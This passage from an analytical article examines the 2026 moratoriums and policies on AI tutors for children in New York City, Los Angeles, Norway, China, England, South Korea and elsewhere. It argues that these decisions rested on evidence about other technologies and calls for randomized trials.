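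New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists the exceptions. Children with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their support plans, and children learning English keep the tools they need. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but may not use it to grade work, monitor behavior or decide who moves up a grade. High schools may apply to pilot five products, and the city has capped the pilots at 50,000 students.

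A separate rule limits screen time. Children up to grade 2 get no individual device time in class. The city recommends at most 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. A tutor that listens to a child read aloud needs a device, so the rule could keep it out of the early grades even if it used no generative AI.

The city said it was disabling the AI in 38 products that schools already used, but did not name them all. An adviser to the mayor said they included Amira, the reading tutor, and the digital version of a Houghton Mifflin Harcourt reading curriculum. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), the publisher replied that its curriculum had no student-facing AI, and the company behind Amira, which 222 schools were using, asked the city what the policy meant for the tutor.

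Amira is a hard case because no LLM runs while a child reads to it. The city defines generative AI as systems that create new content in response to a user's instructions, which describes Khanmigo much better than Amira. One of the first products to lose its AI features may therefore not be an LLM tutor.

#### The city's reasons

Mamdani's main reason was that children learn by struggling with problems alongside teachers and classmates. He added that he had yet to see a study showing benefits in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

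That is close to the truth. The independent Tennessee trial of Khanmigo found a small gain but could not show that the AI caused it. But there is no good evidence that a tutor with guardrails lowers scores at these ages either. The mayor's point is a good reason not to buy a tutor based only on the company's claims, but a much weaker reason to believe that tutors do harm.

Six months earlier, in March, the city had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Its draft guidance sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories and left most student use to teachers' judgment. The city acknowledged in the draft that nobody fully understood the long-term effects on children, but added, "We will not wait for certainty that may never come," Gothamist reported.

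Political pressure explains the reversal better than new research does. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter criticizing the guidance over data privacy and the lack of parent and teacher involvement, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Campaigners also petitioned for a two-year pause in Action Network's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, objecting to Amira's collection of children's voices and to the energy that data centers use. These are legitimate concerns, but a trial of learning would not settle them.

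### Los Angeles

Los Angeles announced its own moratorium within hours of New York's. It covers generative AI on district devices for all of the district's roughly 378,000 students in 2026–27 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The announcement surprised even the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

The district gave a narrower reason than New York did. It said it had restricted access while it reviewed its safeguards (Wickham, 2026, *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*). Its earlier rule had let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship. The pause therefore changes more for teenagers than for most K-8 children, whose access the district had never officially allowed.

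Los Angeles and New York have both restricted AI in schools before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but by August 2023 both were moving toward allowing it. David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, justified the change by citing AI's potential and the jobs students would one day do. Neither reason was based on anything the city had learned from its ban.

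### Norway and China

Norway's near-ban took effect when the school year began in late August 2026. Pupils in grades 1 to 7, aged 6 to 13, should generally not use generative AI. Pupils aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and older students should learn to use it well. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics (Solsvik, 2026, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*).

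A broad fall in test scores had already led Norway to ban smartphones from schools in 2024. The government also wants to pay for more printed books, after years of moving toward tablets. Chatbots can't have caused much of the fall in scores, because ChatGPT was less than two years old when Norway banned phones. The concern that students will skip steps in learning has better support, but the best evidence for it comes from high school and university students using general-purpose chatbots.

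China's education ministry set a similar rule in 2025. Its guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, although teachers may use such tools in class. Older students get more freedom, but no student may hand in AI-generated work as their own. The ministry was concerned that students would rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. Because the rule for primary pupils is aimed at unsupervised use of open-ended tools, it does not target a tutor restricted to one set of fractions exercises and used with a teacher in the room.

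### US states and the federal government

Dozens of US states have introduced or passed bills on AI in schools, according to Wickham. Many of these measures have little to do with tutors. Ohio, for example, passed a law in 2025 that gave school districts until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy but left the content largely to them. The two AI laws that California's governor signed in September 2026 deal with safeguards and auditors for AI in general. AEI (2026), a think tank in Washington, counted 12 state bills introduced in 2026 over concerns that digital tools were replacing teacher-led lessons. For now, local districts usually decide whether schools use LLM tutors. In Chicago, candidates for the school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

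The federal government encourages schools to use AI. President Trump signed an order promoting AI education in April 2025, and in July the U.S. Department of Education told schools that federal grants could pay for AI. The department has since made AI a priority in awarding some of its grants. The American Enterprise Institute, which is often sympathetic to school technology, warned that the department might regret sidestepping parental consent.

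On August 20, 2026, Assistant Secretary Kirsten Baesler wrote to states and districts that they should judge classroom technology by whether it improves learning, not by screen time alone. She left them to set the rules (EdSurge, *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts*, 2026). Days later, Education Secretary Linda McMahon said schools must embrace AI, with safeguards and never as a replacement for teachers (IANS, *AI cannot replace teachers, says US Education Secretary*, 2026).

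Baesler's test is the right one, but it isn't binding, so a district can still spend federal money on a tutor that nobody has tested. In December the administration also withdrew more than 100 education guidance documents, including one on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

### England and El Salvador

In January 2026 the UK government announced plans for AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year in England. Teachers would help design the tools, schools would test them, and the government wanted them ready for general use by the end of 2027. The plan covers Years 9 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 16, so only its youngest pupils fall within the K-8 range.

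The government cited research in which one-to-one tutoring added about five months of progress, but the tutors were human. England's National Tutoring Programme, which also used human tutors, produced much smaller gains once it reached schools across the country. The English plan does at least put trials before the national launch. How much those trials protect children depends on whether they have a proper comparison group and whether ministers would miss their 2027 date if the results were poor.

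El Salvador's plan goes further and reaches younger children. In December 2025 its government and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, announced that they would bring AI tutoring to more than a million public school students over two years. None of the trials described earlier tested Grok.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea has already begun a national rollout of AI textbooks, and did so before there was evidence of their effects. In 2023 its education ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to find each student's level, choose exercises and report to the teacher. Some included a chatbot, but they were closer to adaptive practice software than to an LLM tutor. The ministry wanted every school to use them, starting in March 2025 with math, English and computer science in selected grades, including grades 3, 4 and 7.

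Parents and teachers objected before the launch. More than 50,000 people signed a petition to parliament, many of them worried about screen time. In December 2024 parliament passed a bill to strip the books of their status as official textbooks, but the acting president vetoed it. The ministry then made the books optional for the first year.

About a third of schools signed up. Teachers and students complained of technical faults, errors and extra work, and about half of those schools had stopped using the books by the second semester. In August 2025, after a change of government, parliament passed a law that reduced the books to supplementary material, which schools need not use. The news site Rest of World reported that the government spent about 1.2 trillion won (roughly $850 million) and the publishers about 800 billion won.

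This doesn't show that the software taught badly. One semester of patchy use is too little to judge it by, and because schools chose whether to take part, comparing users with non-users would have revealed little. With so much money at stake, the ministry could have assigned the first year's schools by lottery and learned whether the software worked. The faults would also have surfaced in hundreds of schools instead of thousands.

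### What the evidence was about

| System | Decision for children under 14 | Evidence or reason given | What that evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | One-year ban | No independent study shows a benefit; schools were slow to act on phones | Missing evidence on AI tools; phones and social media |
| Los Angeles | One-year block on school devices | Safeguards need review | Chatbots in general |
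| Norway | Near-ban to age 13 | Falling test scores; children may skip steps | Schooling and screens; chatbots in general |
| China | No unsupervised open-ended use in primary school | Overreliance on AI | Chatbots in general |
| England | Tutoring tools for ages 13 to 16 | One-to-one tutoring raises attainment | Human tutors |
| South Korea | National textbooks, later made optional | Lessons matched to each child | Adaptive software |

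No system in the table based its decision on a trial of LLM tutors with children of the relevant age, and few such trials exist. Systems often justified a decision about one technology with findings about another.

The most common comparison is to phones. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator and former math teacher, said at the mayor's press conference that the state had more than a decade of research on phones and social media when it banned phones in schools, and was right not to wait that long again. This is a fair point about how slowly governments act, but the comparison is of little use for judging tutors, because most of the worry about phones concerns distraction and social media, and a tutor used for 20 minutes under a teacher's supervision involves neither.

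The business case for AI has the same weakness. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) cites a letter in which more than 250 chief executives called for computer science and AI classes in every US high school. High school students may well need to learn how AI works, but that doesn't mean an 8-year-old should learn fractions from an AI tutor.

Gioino also describes Alpha School, a private network that its supporters cite as proof that AI can transform teaching. Students there spend two hours a day on academic work with AI tutoring software, and the school says they rank in the top 1 to 2% nationally. Its New York campus charges close to $65,000 a year and doesn't have to report results to the state. Children whose families can pay that much would probably score well almost anywhere, so the ranking doesn't show how much the software adds.

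### Should schools wait until a tutor is shown to be safe?

The case for waiting is strong where children already have reasonable teaching. Nobody has shown that they would lose much by waiting, and some harms could take years to appear, as the Chinese homework study suggested. Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a California think tank, told Wickham that the lack of long-term research justifies slowing down. Schools also find it hard to remove a product once they have built lessons around it.

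"Shown to be safe" needs a definition. Ruling out even a small loss in learning would take a very large trial, and the company would have changed the model by the time the results came out. New York's March draft pointed out that a school system that demands certainty will never get it. A workable rule would state the largest loss the system is willing to risk, the test that would measure it, and how much the product can change before a new trial is required.

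A ban is also hard to carry out. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that removing AI is technically very difficult now that companies are adding it to so many products. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, compared it to taking the added sugar out of food, according to K-12 Dive. In November, Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI to keep using its search engine. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that the Los Angeles district was still reviewing what to do. A district that bars AI may have to either drop its ban or stop using Google's search engine.

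A school ban does not apply outside school. The evidence of harm is strongest for unsupervised use of general chatbots, which New York's policy hardly addresses. Chalkbeat found little in the policy to help teachers deal with AI use at home.

### What do children lose by waiting?

In the middle grades, the small gain in the Tennessee trial probably came mostly from practice exercises, which New York schools can still use within the screen limits. An average child would therefore likely lose close to nothing by going a year without the AI part.

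The loss could be larger in the early grades, mostly from losing software that isn't an LLM tutor. If New York's 222 Amira schools had gains anything like those of the Texas kindergartners and didn't replace the program, some five-year-olds would be worse off. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said at the press conference that he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking into AI programs, so some families don't see it as a loss.

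Students lose more from a delay in adopting LLM tutors where teachers are scarce. The gain from Gemini in Sierra Leone may not be repeated outside the developer's own trial, but schools there couldn't easily have found extra teachers instead. A government with 70 children to a class has more reason to risk using a tutor than New York does, so a rule that suits Oslo could be a mistake in Freetown.

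### A pause teaches nothing without a trial

Suppose a tutor is equally likely to raise scores by 0.05 SD or to lower them by 0.05 SD. If a city gives it to every child untested, the expected gain is zero, the same as if the city bans it forever. If the city first runs a trial that gives the right answer, and adopts the tutor only if it works, the expected gain is half of 0.05, or 0.025 SD per child for each year of use.

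New York's leaders say they will use the year to study AI's impact. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that the pause looked like a chance to build evidence. But all five pilots are in grades 9 to 12, so they can't show how a tutor affects a nine-year-old. High schools apply to take part, so teachers in the pilots will probably be more enthusiastic than those in any comparison group. The city describes its evaluation plan as "limited" and still in development.

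The ban may incidentally produce a little evidence. The city still gives children screening tests, so it should have the data to compare reading scores in schools that lost Amira with scores in schools that never used it. The comparison would be weak, because schools chose Amira for their own reasons and the new screen limits probably had a larger effect on schools that had relied on devices.

The city could easily run a proper trial. It could invite schools with grades 4 to 8 to volunteer and, with parents' consent, randomly assign classes to use an LLM tutor or do the same exercises without it. By the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 10,400 students in each group. Only one group would use the tutor, and it would include fewer than 2% of the children the moratorium covers. The high school pilots already have room for nearly five times as many students.

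Research on AI in schools is hard to fund. Vendors have little reason to pay for a trial that might ruin sales of their product, and a single district has little reason to pay for answers that every other district would then get free. In October 2026, *We Need Research on AI in Schools* (Langreo, 2026) described a report that called on the federal government to fund such research.

In April 2027, New York's advisory coalition of parents, teachers, officials and experts will recommend what to do next, before the city has that spring's state test scores. It will have evidence from a few months of high school pilots. Unless someone starts a trial with younger children soon, it will have to make recommendations for grades K to 8 without results from the city's own classrooms in those grades.
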